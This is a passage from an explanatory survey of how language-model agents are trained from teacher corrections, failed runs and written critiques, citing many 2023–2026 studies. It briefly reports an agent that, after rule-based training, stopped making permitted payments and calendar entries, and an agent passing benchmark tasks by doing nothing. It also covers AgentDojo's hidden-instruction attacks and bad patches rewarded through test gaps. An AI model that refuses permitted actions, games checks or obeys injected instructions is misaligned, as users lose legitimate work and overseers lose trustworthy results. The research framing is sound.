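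Some runs passed the tests even though the agent had been stuck in a loop for part of the time, usually reading a file in small pieces over many turns. Lauffer and colleagues therefore also removed every run that had the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. This took out 8.5% of the smaller student's runs and 3.6% of the larger one's.

Without the filter, the smaller student's score fell from 17% to 11% on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of issues. That was below the 13.3% it scored before this training. The larger student's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 40.0% to 36.4%. A few percent of bad runs can lower scores this much because a loop adds dozens of nearly identical examples.

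Training on the student's own turns could also do harm. When the researchers included those turns in training, the larger student solved 31.8%, barely more than the 31.2% it started with, although including them made no difference for the smaller student. When they trained each student only on its own passing runs, after the same repetition filter, the smaller one gained little or nothing and the larger one became much worse.

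*DeepSeekMath* had found that training on a model's own correct answers helped in maths, so this harm isn't inevitable. But an agent run that passes can still contain many poor turns.

The best time for the switch is less clear. Switches in turns 0 to 6 gave 31.0%, those in turns 7 to 15 gave 32.4%, and those in turns 16 to 30 gave 32.6%. The researchers conclude that later switches help more, but the highest and lowest results differ by eight tasks out of 500.

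### Mixing student and teacher turns

Li, Qiang and colleagues stayed closer to the original DAgger. In their main method, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act at each turn, and the teacher labels every turn. In a second version, the student starts and the teacher finishes, but unlike in on-policy expert corrections, the student also trains on teacher labels for its own turns. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

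| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Random mix of turns (DAgger) | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These scores compare training methods on small models. The best current agents solve many more of these tasks.

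For both students, DAgger leads on-policy distillation by 17 or 18 of the 466 tasks that the researchers could run. The comparison with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method from the first section, is less fair. GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, while the other methods drew on 2,338. It also learns only from the student's unaided attempts, and a student that solves about one task in ten gives it few successes to learn from.

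The label "DAgger" also needs qualifying, because the student never acted alone during data collection. The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three, so the situations came from a mix of both models' actions. This may be part of why the method works. Weak students left alone often get stuck early, and the teacher's turns carry the run to later stages of the task. Early in training, with about 3,000 examples, the smaller DAgger student solved 20 of 100 test tasks, compared with 13 for the student trained by on-policy distillation.

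### When the teacher grades the student's own actions

*UOPD* (2026) describes on-policy distillation as the dominant way to distill a large model into a small one. In this method, the teacher grades the student's actions instead of replacing them. But in an agent's run, the teacher has to grade each action given a long history of the student's mistakes, which is unlike anything the teacher would have produced.

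Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, measured the probability that the teacher assigned to the student's text. This probability fell with each turn, and the problem barely improved between training steps 100 and 200. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the teacher's grades become unreliable, but the teacher could also assign low probabilities because the student's actions were bad.

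*State-OPD* (2026) tested the teacher more directly by stopping students partway through simulated household tasks and letting a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish. The teacher saw the past actions and observations, either with or without the student's written reasoning. When it took over from a 4-billion-parameter student, leaving out the reasoning raised its success rate by 0.8 percentage points at early takeovers and by 20.3 points at late ones. Since the actions and observations were the same in both cases, the student's reasoning must have caused the additional failures.

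The usual training measure, the gap between student and teacher, can hide this problem. With the full history, the gap shrank in later turns because the teacher's probabilities had moved towards the student's, not because the student had improved. The teacher's guidance had become worse.

As a remedy, Li, Zheng and colleagues let the teacher take some of the turns, as in DAgger. The probability that the teacher takes a turn falls from 1 to 0 over the first 80% of training. Averaged over three student sizes, this gave success rates 25.5% higher, in relative terms, than plain on-policy distillation. *State-OPD* retested the method with a different teacher and found that it helped a 1.7-billion-parameter student (20.4% compared with 18.9%) but not a 4-billion-parameter one (25.2% compared with 26.1%). Larger students may need less help from the teacher, though each figure comes from a single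 training run.

As a remedy, *State-OPD* proposes hiding the student's earlier reasoning from the teacher while the student still sees it. Combined with extra sampling in situations where the student was uncertain, this raised the larger student's average to 31.7%. The smaller student reached 20.8%, hardly better than with mixed turns.

Other methods intervene only at some turns. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) applies the teacher's grades selectively, because grades late in a run may be less dependable. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) estimates how much the student and teacher disagree, and uses that estimate to determine whether to keep the student's action or replace it with the teacher's.

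### Teachers who know too much

Correcting a student can be harder than doing the task. *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025) gives the example of heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. If the student has put the wrong object in the microwave, the expert first has to notice the mistake and take the object out. A demonstrator who never makes that mistake doesn't need to know how to fix it.

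The LEAP method helps the teacher by giving it privileged information, facts that are available during training but not when the agent is in use. In a simulated house, these are the locations of objects, and in a simulated shop, they are the attributes of the right product. For the coding agent, they could be the patch that the project's developers eventually accepted.

The teacher may recommend actions based on information the student doesn't have. Asked to find a kettle, a teacher with full information sends the student straight to stove burner 4, even though the student can't see the kettle there from where it stands. Training on this label doesn't teach the student to search, and in the next house it may go straight to an empty burner. Similarly, a teacher that has read the accepted patch might tell the coding agent to edit export.py before the agent has opened any file.

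LEAP addresses this by letting the teacher use the hidden facts without revealing them. It instructs the teacher to give a correction and a reason the student could have thought of. In the kettle example, the teacher says that kettles are more likely to be on stove burners or countertops than in drawers. For the coding agent, the teacher could advise searching for other callers of format_phone before changing the function.

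Choudhury and Sodhi tested five versions of the teacher's instructions on ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks. The student solved 65.7% of tasks before any corrections. After one round with a teacher that used no hidden facts, it solved 73.1%. With the middle version, which used hidden facts without revealing them, it solved 91.0%. It solved only 5.2% with the version that revealed them freely, so corrections that the student can't follow can be far worse than none.

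After three rounds with GPT-4o as the teacher, the 8-billion-parameter student solved 91.8% of tasks, while GPT-4o without hidden facts solved 65.7%. The student also reached 91.8% when the privileged teacher was a copy of itself. Part of this gain is probably specific to ALFWorld. The researchers say the student mainly learned to search more efficiently, and that GPT-4o's expectations about where objects belong come from the internet and don't always match the game. A student could learn where the game tends to put objects without getting better at searching elsewhere. On a set of command-line tasks where GPT-4o was already strong, the best student scored about the same as GPT-4o, 71.8% compared with 71.3%.

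More recent work gives the teacher other kinds of hidden knowledge. In *Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (2026), the teacher grades the student's actions after seeing records of other runs and what happened later in the student's own run. With hindsight, the teacher can spot a mistake that looked harmless at the time, but it could also mark down a sensible action that happened to fail. One safeguard is to use guidance based on hidden knowledge only when the student's situation matches one that the reference material covers. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention* describes an existing method that does this.

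### When an expert is too costly or too weak

DAgger needs an expert answer at every turn. Li, Qiang and colleagues collected five rounds of 512 runs, which comes to about 100,000 answers if each run has 40 turns. At one minute each, a person would need about 1,700 hours, so in practice full DAgger needs a model as the expert. LEAP needs corrections only on failed runs and only at the steps that matter most, which is more realistic for human experts.

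If the expert finishes the run, the student's turns don't need to be labelled, but many of the finished runs fail. In Lauffer and colleagues' work, 62% of runs passed on the first set of tasks but only 12% on a harder set, where it took about eight runs to get a usable one. On-policy distillation takes less compute per turn because the teacher only reads the student's text instead of writing its own, but it requires access to the teacher's probabilities.

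A model with a strong benchmark score may still be unable to correct a particular student model. The score measures how well the model does from the beginning of a task, but the student needs help partway through a run that has gone wrong. Before training, a developer can restore a sample of the student's unfinished runs and compare how often the expert and the student complete them. If the expert doesn't do clearly better, its corrections probably aren't worth collecting.

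*Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) points out that even a good correction from a teacher helps only if the student can complete the task from there. For example, the teacher might start a large rewrite that only the teacher could finish. The method therefore tests the teacher's action at selected turns by letting the student continue from it, and strengthens the training signal only if the final result improves. This requires extra runs and a reliable verifier.

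A student can outperform its teacher. In *State-OPD*, the larger student solved 43.4% of one set of household tasks, while its teacher solved 38.4%. But a developer training the strongest model available has no stronger model to use as a teacher. The agent can then learn only from human experts, privileged copies of itself, and the results of its own attempts.

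## Learning from failed runs

An agent with no stronger teacher can still learn from its own attempts, though on demanding tasks most of them may fail. *Learning From Failure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers who keep only successful runs may discard more than 60% of the total. Behaviour cloning treats every run it receives as an example to copy. Other methods also use the fact that a run failed, and each changes a different part of the common objective.

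| Use of the failed run | What else it requires | Change to the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Compare it with a better run (DPO) | A better run on the same task | Negative w for the failed run, positive w for the better one |
| Push it down alone (KTO) | Only the label "bad" | Negative w |
| Score a group of attempts (GRPO) | Several attempts at the task with different results | w depends on the group's average |
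| Mark it as a failure | Successful runs with the opposite mark | An extra sentence in s, w = 1 |
| Relabel it | A task that the run did complete | A new task x, w = 1 |

### Comparing a failed run with a better one

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed DPO to train language models on people's choices between two answers. For an agent, the two answers become two runs on the same task, and a verifier usually makes the choice. If τ⁺ is the better run and τ⁻ the worse one, the loss for the pair is

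L = − log σ( β · [ r(τ⁺) − r(τ⁻) ] ), where r(τ) = log π(τ) − log π_ref(τ)

- π(τ) is the probability of all the agent's actions in run τ, so log π(τ) is the sum of log π(a | s) over its turns.
- π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. r(τ) therefore measures how much more likely the run has become.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.
- β sets how strongly training holds the model to π_ref. A common value is 0.1.

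The loss comes from the reinforcement-learning problem of maximising the reward R minus β times the model's divergence from π_ref. The best policy gives each run a probability proportional to π_ref(τ) · exp(R(τ)/β). Solving for the reward gives R(τ) = β · r(τ) plus a constant that depends only on the task. If people prefer τ⁺ to τ⁻ with probability σ(R(τ⁺) − R(τ⁻)), the constant cancels, and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the loss above. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model and no new runs during training.

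In the common objective, the better run gets the weight β · σ(β[r(τ⁻) − r(τ⁺)]) and the worse run gets the same weight with a minus sign. With β = 0.1, both weights start with a magnitude of 0.05. They shrink to about 0.005 once β[r(τ⁺) − r(τ⁻)] reaches 3, so training shifts to pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the σ factor could make the model's output degenerate.

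In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to agents in a method called ETO. They first trained an agent to imitate expert demonstrations. The agent then attempted each training task once, and they paired its run with the expert's whenever the two earned different rewards. They trained the agent on these pairs and had it attempt the tasks again.

With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, ETO raised the average reward from 63.1 to 67.4 on WebShop and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar variants of simulated science experiments. Adding the agent's own successes to the demonstrations raised it only to 63.6 and 54.3, so most of the gain seems to come from the comparison with failures.

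With ETO, the agent's performance fell in both environments after the third round, and on ALFWorld it was already worse than with cloning alone after the second. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round compared new failures with the same demonstrations. ETO also depends on a competent starting agent. Without cloning, it lowered the untrained model's reward on WebShop from 17.9 to 12.5. Rejection sampling alone raised the model's reward to 48.4, and applying ETO afterwards raised it to 51.2.

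*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used DPO on a larger scale. It trained an 8-billion-parameter web-research agent on about 21,000 pairs, using a language model to score several runs per task. DPO improved the cloned agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. For comparison, the researchers tried 50 steps of GRPO, which cost about $350 in search fees and took 20 to 30 minutes per step. DPO avoids those fees during training, though collecting the runs also requires searches.

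### Pushing down a failed run alone

Many failed runs have no successful partner. KTO, which *KTO* (2024) introduced, needs only a label of good or bad for each run, the kind of signal that a user's thumbs-down supplies. The loss is the average of λ − v, where

v = λ_good · σ(β[r(τ) − z]) for a good run

v = λ_bad · σ(β[z − r(τ)]) for a bad run

Here r(τ) has the same meaning as in DPO, and λ is λ_good or λ_bad depending on the label. Raising λ_good can compensate for a dataset with few successes. The baseline z estimates how far the model has drifted from π_ref on average, and it is held fixed during an update. KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, z is that reference point.

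For a failed run, the resulting w is negative and largest in magnitude when r(τ) is close to z. It shrinks toward zero if the run has already become very unlikely, which stops KTO from lowering the run's probability indefinitely. A fixed negative weight would keep lowering it, because a log-probability can fall without limit. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a simpler penalty for verified failures and clips its weights to keep training stable.

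A failure label marks an action to avoid but doesn't identify a better one. In the phone-number example, the policy gave editing format_phone a probability of 0.6, searching for other callers 0.1, and all other actions 0.3. Suppose training lowers the probability of the bad edit to 0.2 and the remaining actions share the freed 0.4 in proportion to their probabilities. The search rises only to 0.2, while all other actions rise to 0.6. Lowering the probability of failed actions therefore works better when the model's other likely actions are good. This fits with *Mirage or Method?* (2025), which found that training on wrong answers alone can be effective when a model is already strong in the subject.

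### Scoring a group of attempts

GRPO, the method from the first section that compares several attempts at one task, gives attempt i with reward Rᵢ the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

When two of eight attempts at the phone-number bug pass, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Dividing the simple weights of +0.75 and −0.25 by this gives about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If only one attempt passes, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so rare successes get more weight.

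A group of eight failures still gives no signal. On a task the agent solves 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸). DPO can learn from such a group if an expert has solved the task, and KTO can lower the probability of all eight attempts.

GRPO then maximises the average, over all the tokens the agent wrote, of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the agent wrote it, and clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token in a successful run earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a failed run gets no further push once its probability has fallen by 20%. This limits how far a single batch of runs can move the model.

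### Which turn was to blame

DPO, KTO and GRPO usually apply one label to the whole run. In the failed phone-number run, opening export.py gets as much blame as breaking format_phone. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions caused the result.

Comparing attempts solves part of this problem. If all eight attempts open with the same search, the weights on that search add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. DPO also cancels out an opening that both runs share word for word. However, if one attempt looks for other callers and then fails because of a typing error, GRPO makes the best action in the group less likely. More attempts would even this out only if some of them also looked for other callers.

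Labels on individual turns can avoid this if they are accurate. Song and colleagues, who acknowledge that ETO treats the agent as wrong from its first action, tried a version that compared single actions. It replayed the expert's run up to some turn, let the agent choose the next action, and judged that action by the final reward. With the settings that had given ETO a reward of 67.4 on WebShop, the reward fell to 8.3. Gentler settings raised it to 62.8, slightly below cloning. The researchers suspect that the final reward was a poor measure of any single action.

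Better estimates require more computation or labour. A developer can restart the environment at a given turn and measure how often the agent succeeds from there, but running eight continuations from every turn of a 40-turn run adds 320 partial runs. Human annotators are expensive, as the study of failed command-line runs showed, and judge models make mistakes. A program can label steps at little expense if it can recognise the bad action.

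### Labels from a rule checker

Many agents work under written rules, for example that they may send money only to someone the user has named. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) uses a program called a gate, which Yu had already built from rules like this to check each tool call and block forbidden ones. The gate can also replay recorded runs and mark the exact call that broke a rule.

The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails, web pages and other data that an agent reads. The gate flagged violations in 71 of the 570 successful training runs. In 26 of these, it had wrongly refused something the user asked for. In the other 45, about 8% of the successful runs, the agent completed the task but also did something forbidden. A filter based on success alone would have kept those 45 runs as examples to copy.

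Yu compared two ways of using the gate in training. The first removed rule-breaking runs from the set of successful runs before cloning. The second trained the resulting agent further with DPO, pairing successful runs that followed the rules with rule-breaking runs cut off right after the forbidden call. Control groups used other failures as the worse run in each pair. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter agent on new user tasks, with the gate switched off.

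| Training | Runs that broke a rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Cloning all successes | 30.8% | 35.4% |
| Cloning rule-abiding successes | 28.8% | 40.2% |
| DPO with failures that broke no rule | 31.9% | 41.0% |
| DPO with any failures | 20.2% | 45.1% |
| DPO with rule-breaking runs | 10.3% | 39.9% |

Filtering helped little because most successful runs already had no violations. The forbidden calls were mainly in the runs the filter threw away. The controls also show that DPO alone did not cause the improvement. The agent learned nothing about the rules from failures without violations, and training on "any failures" helped because 55% of them happened to include a violation.

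Cutting at the forbidden call probably helped as well. In a single training run, the agent broke a rule in 9.2% of its runs with that cut and in 16.9% with a cut at a random turn, but the uncertainty range for this difference reaches zero. Choosing the right runs mattered more than finding the exact turn. The agent broke a rule in 22.0% of its runs when the worse examples were runs in which an attack had succeeded.

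### Marking failures in the input

NAT, a method from Wang, Li and colleagues, keeps ordinary fine-tuning but adds a sentence to each task. For successful runs, the sentence is a request for a correct answer, and for failed runs, it is a request for an incorrect one. The agent learns to produce both, and in use it always receives the request for a correct answer.

In 2024, researchers tested whether training on failed runs helps a model solve maths problems with a calculator tool. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 successful runs averaged 55.9% across four test sets. Adding failed runs without labelling them as failures raised the average to 63.4%, and labelling them raised it to 64.6%, so most of the gain came from having more runs to copy. With 5,000 successful runs, the scores were 64.2%, 65.0% and 67.4%, so the labels mattered more than the extra data.

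Failed runs can be useful training data because many of their steps are correct. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 maths solutions that all ended in wrong answers. The model scored 41.7% on AIME'24, compared with 52.8% after training on correct solutions to the same problems. The standard instruction-tuned version of the model scored 10.0%.

The failures have to be good attempts, though. In the NAT experiments, replacing GPT-3.5's failures with those of a much weaker model lowered the average to 52.7%, below the 55.9% without any failures. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) similarly found that plausible wrong answers are far more effective in training than obviously wrong ones. *ReflectRL* (2026) reports that the reasoning in strong models' failures stays valid for longer before a localised mistake, which may make these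 failures especially useful.

A later version of the work, *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), compared the marker with DPO. Training with the marker averaged 55.9% on the maths tests, compared with 51.0% for cloning successes and 49.6% for DPO. DPO was at a disadvantage because it needs a success and a failure on the same question, and many questions had produced only failures. The result supports using the marker when successes are scarce, but it doesn't show that markers are better in general.

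### Relabelling a failure with another goal

A run that fails one task may be a good demonstration of another. Suppose a user wants a supplier below a set price, and the agent compares seven suppliers but chooses one above the limit. The comparison would be a correct answer to a request without that limit. Replacing the original goal with one the agent reached is called hindsight relabelling, an idea from a 2017 reinforcement-learning method.

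Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, automated this for language-model agents in four steps:

1. A program or a language model classifies the failure and discards runs with serious flaws, such as invented observations.
2. It lists what the run achieved, using only what the tools returned.
3. A language model writes a new task that the run completed, and a second, independently trained model checks the match. The first model gets up to three tries.
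4. The software saves the run with its new task for fine-tuning. It also creates a DPO pair in which the run with its new task beats the same run with its old task.

Ding collected 500 successful and 3,000 failed runs on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and tested the trained agents on different tasks. Relabelling the failures cost $2.98. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model were as follows.

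| Training data or method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Failures, unchanged | 13.9% |
| Failures marked as failures | 14.5% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| ETO | 21.0% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% |

AgentHER beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 11.4 points across four models and two benchmarks. The models are old, and current agents solve far more of these tasks, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores. Runs that were incomplete or missed a constraint helped most, while runs that ended in tool errors helped least because they had achieved little that could be described as a new task.

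When Ding labelled the failed runs with random tasks, the agent still solved 20.4%, more than with successes alone, so some of the gain must come from seeing more examples of how to operate the websites. Matching each run to a task it fits accounts for most of the rest. Human annotators judged 97.1% of the accepted matches valid. Without the confidence filter, 15% were invalid and the agent solved 22.3%.

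Relabelling can also hide a mistake. The failed phone-number run did complete the task "make format_phone return an empty string when the number is missing". But an agent trained on it as a demonstration of that task learns to change a shared function without looking for other callers or running the full test suite.

### Errors that stay in the context

A failed action can do harm even when it changes nothing in the environment, because the action and its error message stay in the history the agent reads. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on ALFWorld.

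An 8-billion-parameter agent solved 40.1% of tasks when its history contained no errors and 6.7% when errors filled at least 40% of the text. Hard tasks could explain this gap, since they cause more errors and are solved less often. To test the effect of the errors themselves, researchers paused runs and inserted failed actions that left the environment unchanged. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered the rate, but by 1.9 to 3.8 points less than the errors did.

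Their training method, TFAS, gives the agent a second score, the share of its tool calls that ran without an error. It computes a separate GRPO advantage for each score and mixes them:

A = (1 − λ) · A_success + λ · A_tool

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the tool score. Even if all eight attempts fail, A_tool can favour the ones with fewer errors. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 41.2% of tasks with TFAS, compared with 31.2% with the success reward alone. Errors took up 2.8% of its history with TFAS, down from 8.7%. TFAS gave the highest accuracy in all six combinations of model and environment.

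The tool score measures whether a call ran, not whether it was a good choice. Every call in the phone-number run worked, so that run would get a perfect score. TFAS also gives every token in a run the same advantage, so it doesn't solve the credit-assignment problem.

### How learning from failure goes wrong

A wrong label pushes the model in the wrong direction, and some methods amplify the error. If seven attempts fail and a bad patch passes because the tests have a gap, GRPO gives the bad patch +2.65, the largest weight in the group. DPO can also amplify a wrong label. If the model has learned to prefer the better run, so that β times the gap is 3, reversing the label gives the pair about 20 times the weight it would have with the correct label. KTO reduces the weight of examples far from its baseline, which may explain why *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024)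 describes it as resilient to noisy preference data.

Training an agent to avoid bad actions can also make it avoid legitimate ones. After Yu's training, the agent almost stopped sending money, with allowed payments falling from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. The rule-abiding training runs contained no payments, so the agent had no examples of legitimate ones. It also stopped creating calendar events in the travel tasks, even though the training runs included 25 legitimate ones. Its success rate on travel tasks that required changing a record fell from 64.3% to zero.

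Overall success rates can hide an agent's failure to take permitted actions. On a separate set of airline tasks, an agent trained with DPO made no changes to any booking in 60 runs, yet it passed 31.7% of them, compared with 21.7% for the untrained agent. The benchmark checks the final state of the database, so an agent can apparently pass some tasks by doing nothing. Developers should count how often an agent takes restricted actions when the rules permit them. Yu also recommends replaying the starting model's runs through the rule checker before training, to find legitimate requests that the checker refuses.

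Training with DPO to make a bad run less likely can make good runs less likely too. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two runs. If the log-probability of the good run falls by 2 and that of the bad run falls by 5, the loss improves even though the good run is now about seven times less likely. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) reports a case in which correct and incorrect tool calls differed by only a few tokens, and the probabilities of both fell during training. Near misses, though informative, are therefore risky to use with DPO. Yu's training added an ordinary cloning loss on the better run, which directly rewards keeping that run likely.

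### Supplying the lessons as text

Instead of changing its weights, an agent can save its past runs, or lessons drawn from them, and read them before the next task. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared several ways to do this with three models on three benchmarks. The average success rates were:

| What the agent could read | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 40.6% |
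| Stored lessons | 49.0% |
| Stored lessons and past runs | 49.3% |
| Stored past runs | 53.5% |
| Past runs, or temporary advice based on them | 59.9% |

On average, every kind of memory tested beat having none, despite the paper's title. But agents did worse with stored lessons than with the runs those lessons came from. The best method kept only the runs and their results. For each new task, it either showed the agent some similar runs or wrote advice based on them, then deleted the advice afterwards. Storing the advice for later tasks lowered the success rate in all four settings tested, in one case from 54.7% to 26.7%.

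The researchers attribute this to a cycle in which a faulty lesson shapes later runs, and a new lesson drawn from those runs repeats the fault. Deleting the original lesson doesn't remove the runs it influenced. The evidence for this cycle consists of associations between old and new lessons, so it is weaker than the evidence that storing advice hurts. Repeatedly training an agent on its own runs could create a similar cycle, but a developer couldn't simply delete the faulty lesson because it would be part of the weights.

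## Learning from written critiques

Developers can also train written lessons into an agent's weights. A critique is more informative than a score because it can identify the bad turn and recommend a better action. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a redundant but correct answer and a compact one full of typos might both score 0.8, though they need different changes. A critique can also help when every attempt at a task fails, because GRPO then has no difference in scores to learn from.

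Developers use critiques in three main ways. They can train the agent on work it has revised in response to a critique, train it to judge actions, or train it to act without a critique the way it would if given one.

### Training on revised actions

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Lighthouse of Language*, developed Critique-Guided Improvement, which pairs an actor with a critic. Both are 8-billion-parameter models. Each turn works like this:

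1. The actor proposes five actions.
2. The critic assesses whether each action is possible, helps with the task and avoids wasted steps. It then gives a grade and suggests a revision.
3. The actor reads the critiques and writes the action that the environment carries out.

The critic learned from critiques written by a stronger model that could see an expert's run on the same task. The researchers kept only critiques from runs that succeeded. They then trained the actor for three rounds on expert runs, its own successful runs, pairs of critiques and revised actions, and some general conversations.

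The actor and critic together scored an average of 74.2 out of 100 across a simulated shop, science experiments and a crafting game. An actor trained by repeated rejection sampling scored 58.2, and the untrained actor scored 12.7. However, the critic was still helping during the test, while the rejection-sampling actor worked alone, so the comparison doesn't measure what the actor learned to do by itself. The largest gain was on the science experiments (78.4 compared with 41.4), where the training tasks came from the benchmark's test set and may overlap with the evaluation tasks.

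The study gives better evidence that agents need practice in using critiques. Adding the trained critic raised the untrained actor's score from 12.7 to 61.4, but raised the score of an actor trained to imitate expert runs only from 51.7 to 62.2. Leaving the pairs of critiques and revised actions out of the first training round lowered the average score from 68.5 to 50.4.

### Training on the original work with its critique

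A developer can also skip the revision and train on the original work with the critique placed before it. Luo and colleagues call the result a feedback-conditional policy. It extends the "correct" and "incorrect" markers of NAT to any written comment. The loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and with enough data the model approaches

π(a | s, c) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · p(c | s, a)

Here c is the critique, π_ref is the original model, and p(c | s, a) is the chance that a reviewer would write c about action a. When using the trained model, the developer replaces c with praise.

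Suppose a reviewer would call editing format_phone "careful" 10% of the time, searching for other callers 90%, and anything else 20%. Multiplying these by the actions' original probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 gives 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06. After dividing by their sum, 0.21, the probability of searching is about 0.43, up from 0.1. The model learns the reviewer's probabilities from examples, so nobody has to calculate them.

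Luo and colleagues tested this on maths problems, with GPT-5-nano writing the critiques. Training on a fixed set of answers raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 28.8%, less than the 30.4% from rejection sampling. They then had the model write new answers in response to praise, collected new critiques of those answers and trained on them. This raised accuracy to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% from GRPO with scores from the same judge.

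The method can also amplify side effects of the feedback's wording. When the praise mentioned conciseness, answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so the researchers removed comments about length. Critiques in the style of ordinary users worked less well than those in the style of professional reviewers (32.8% compared with 35.3% in a separate set of runs), but still better than no training. All the feedback was simulated, and every task needed only a single answer, so the results may not carry over to agents.

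### Learning to judge actions

*Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) teaches an agent to write its own critiques. At each turn of an expert's run, the untrained agent proposes an action. If this action differs from the expert's, the agent sees both in random order, reasons about them and picks one. It earns a reward of 1 for picking the expert's action, whatever its reasoning. The agent then goes through ordinary cloning and, optionally, reinforcement learning. In use, it acts without comparing pairs.

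Across two models and three sets of simulated tasks, adding the judging stage raised the average score by 5.85 points over cloning alone and by 4.12 points over cloning followed by reinforcement learning. Extra training time doesn't explain the gain, because doubling the amount of cloning on the science experiments left Qwen3-8B's score at 22.0, while judging followed by cloning raised it to 32.9. Part of the benefit probably comes from the pairs themselves, since DPO on the same pairs gave a little under half of the full pipeline's gain.

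The reward assumes that the expert's action is better than the agent's. In the phone-number example, the programmer opens export.py and then looks for other callers. An agent that suggests looking for callers first would be marked wrong, although either order works. Liu and colleagues consider the assumption safe in their environments, where the untrained agent is much weaker than the expert. The assumption becomes riskier as the agent improves.

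### Self-distillation

Self-distillation trains a model to act as if it had read the critique. It is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, so it needs no stronger model. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a version called SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation):

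1. The model makes several attempts at a problem.
2. The environment returns feedback f on each attempt, such as an error message or a failed test. If another attempt at the problem passed, f can include that attempt as a sample solution.
3. The same model, now with f in its prompt, reads the original attempt. It writes nothing new. The software records the probability it gives to each possible next token.
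4. An update moves the model without f towards those probabilities.

The loss is

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π(· | sₜ, f) )

where sₜ is the problem plus the first t − 1 tokens of the attempt. KL(p ‖ q), the sum of p · log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, measures how far apart two distributions are and is 0 when they match. During an update, the teacher's side stays fixed. Otherwise the teacher could move towards the student and learn to ignore f.

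Suppose that, after reading the critique of the phone-number run, the model lowers the probability of editing format_phone from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises the probability of searching for other callers from 0.1 to 0.6. If each action is one token and the probabilities of the other actions, which total 0.3, don't change, the KL term for this turn is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.6), or about 0.9. At turns where the critique doesn't change any probabilities, the loss is 0, so SDPO doesn't penalise those turns, whereas GRPO would.

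On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems, SDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. When the model was instead trained to copy successful answers it had written with the feedback in its prompt, its accuracy reached 42.7%, so learning from the teacher's probabilities worked better than copying revisions.

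The feedback consisted of error messages and sample solutions, not reviewers' critiques, and the sample solutions mattered at least as much as the error messages. In shorter training runs, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with sample solutions alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5%, apparently because the teacher then tended to stick to that attempt.

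SDPO can be unstable because the teacher changes along with the student. When the teacher always used the student's latest weights, training eventually diverged and accuracy never rose above 36.1%. A frozen teacher reached 48.8%, and teachers held close to their earlier weights reached 49.3% and 50.6%. SDPO also needs a model that understands feedback well, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

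### Gains that vanish on new problems

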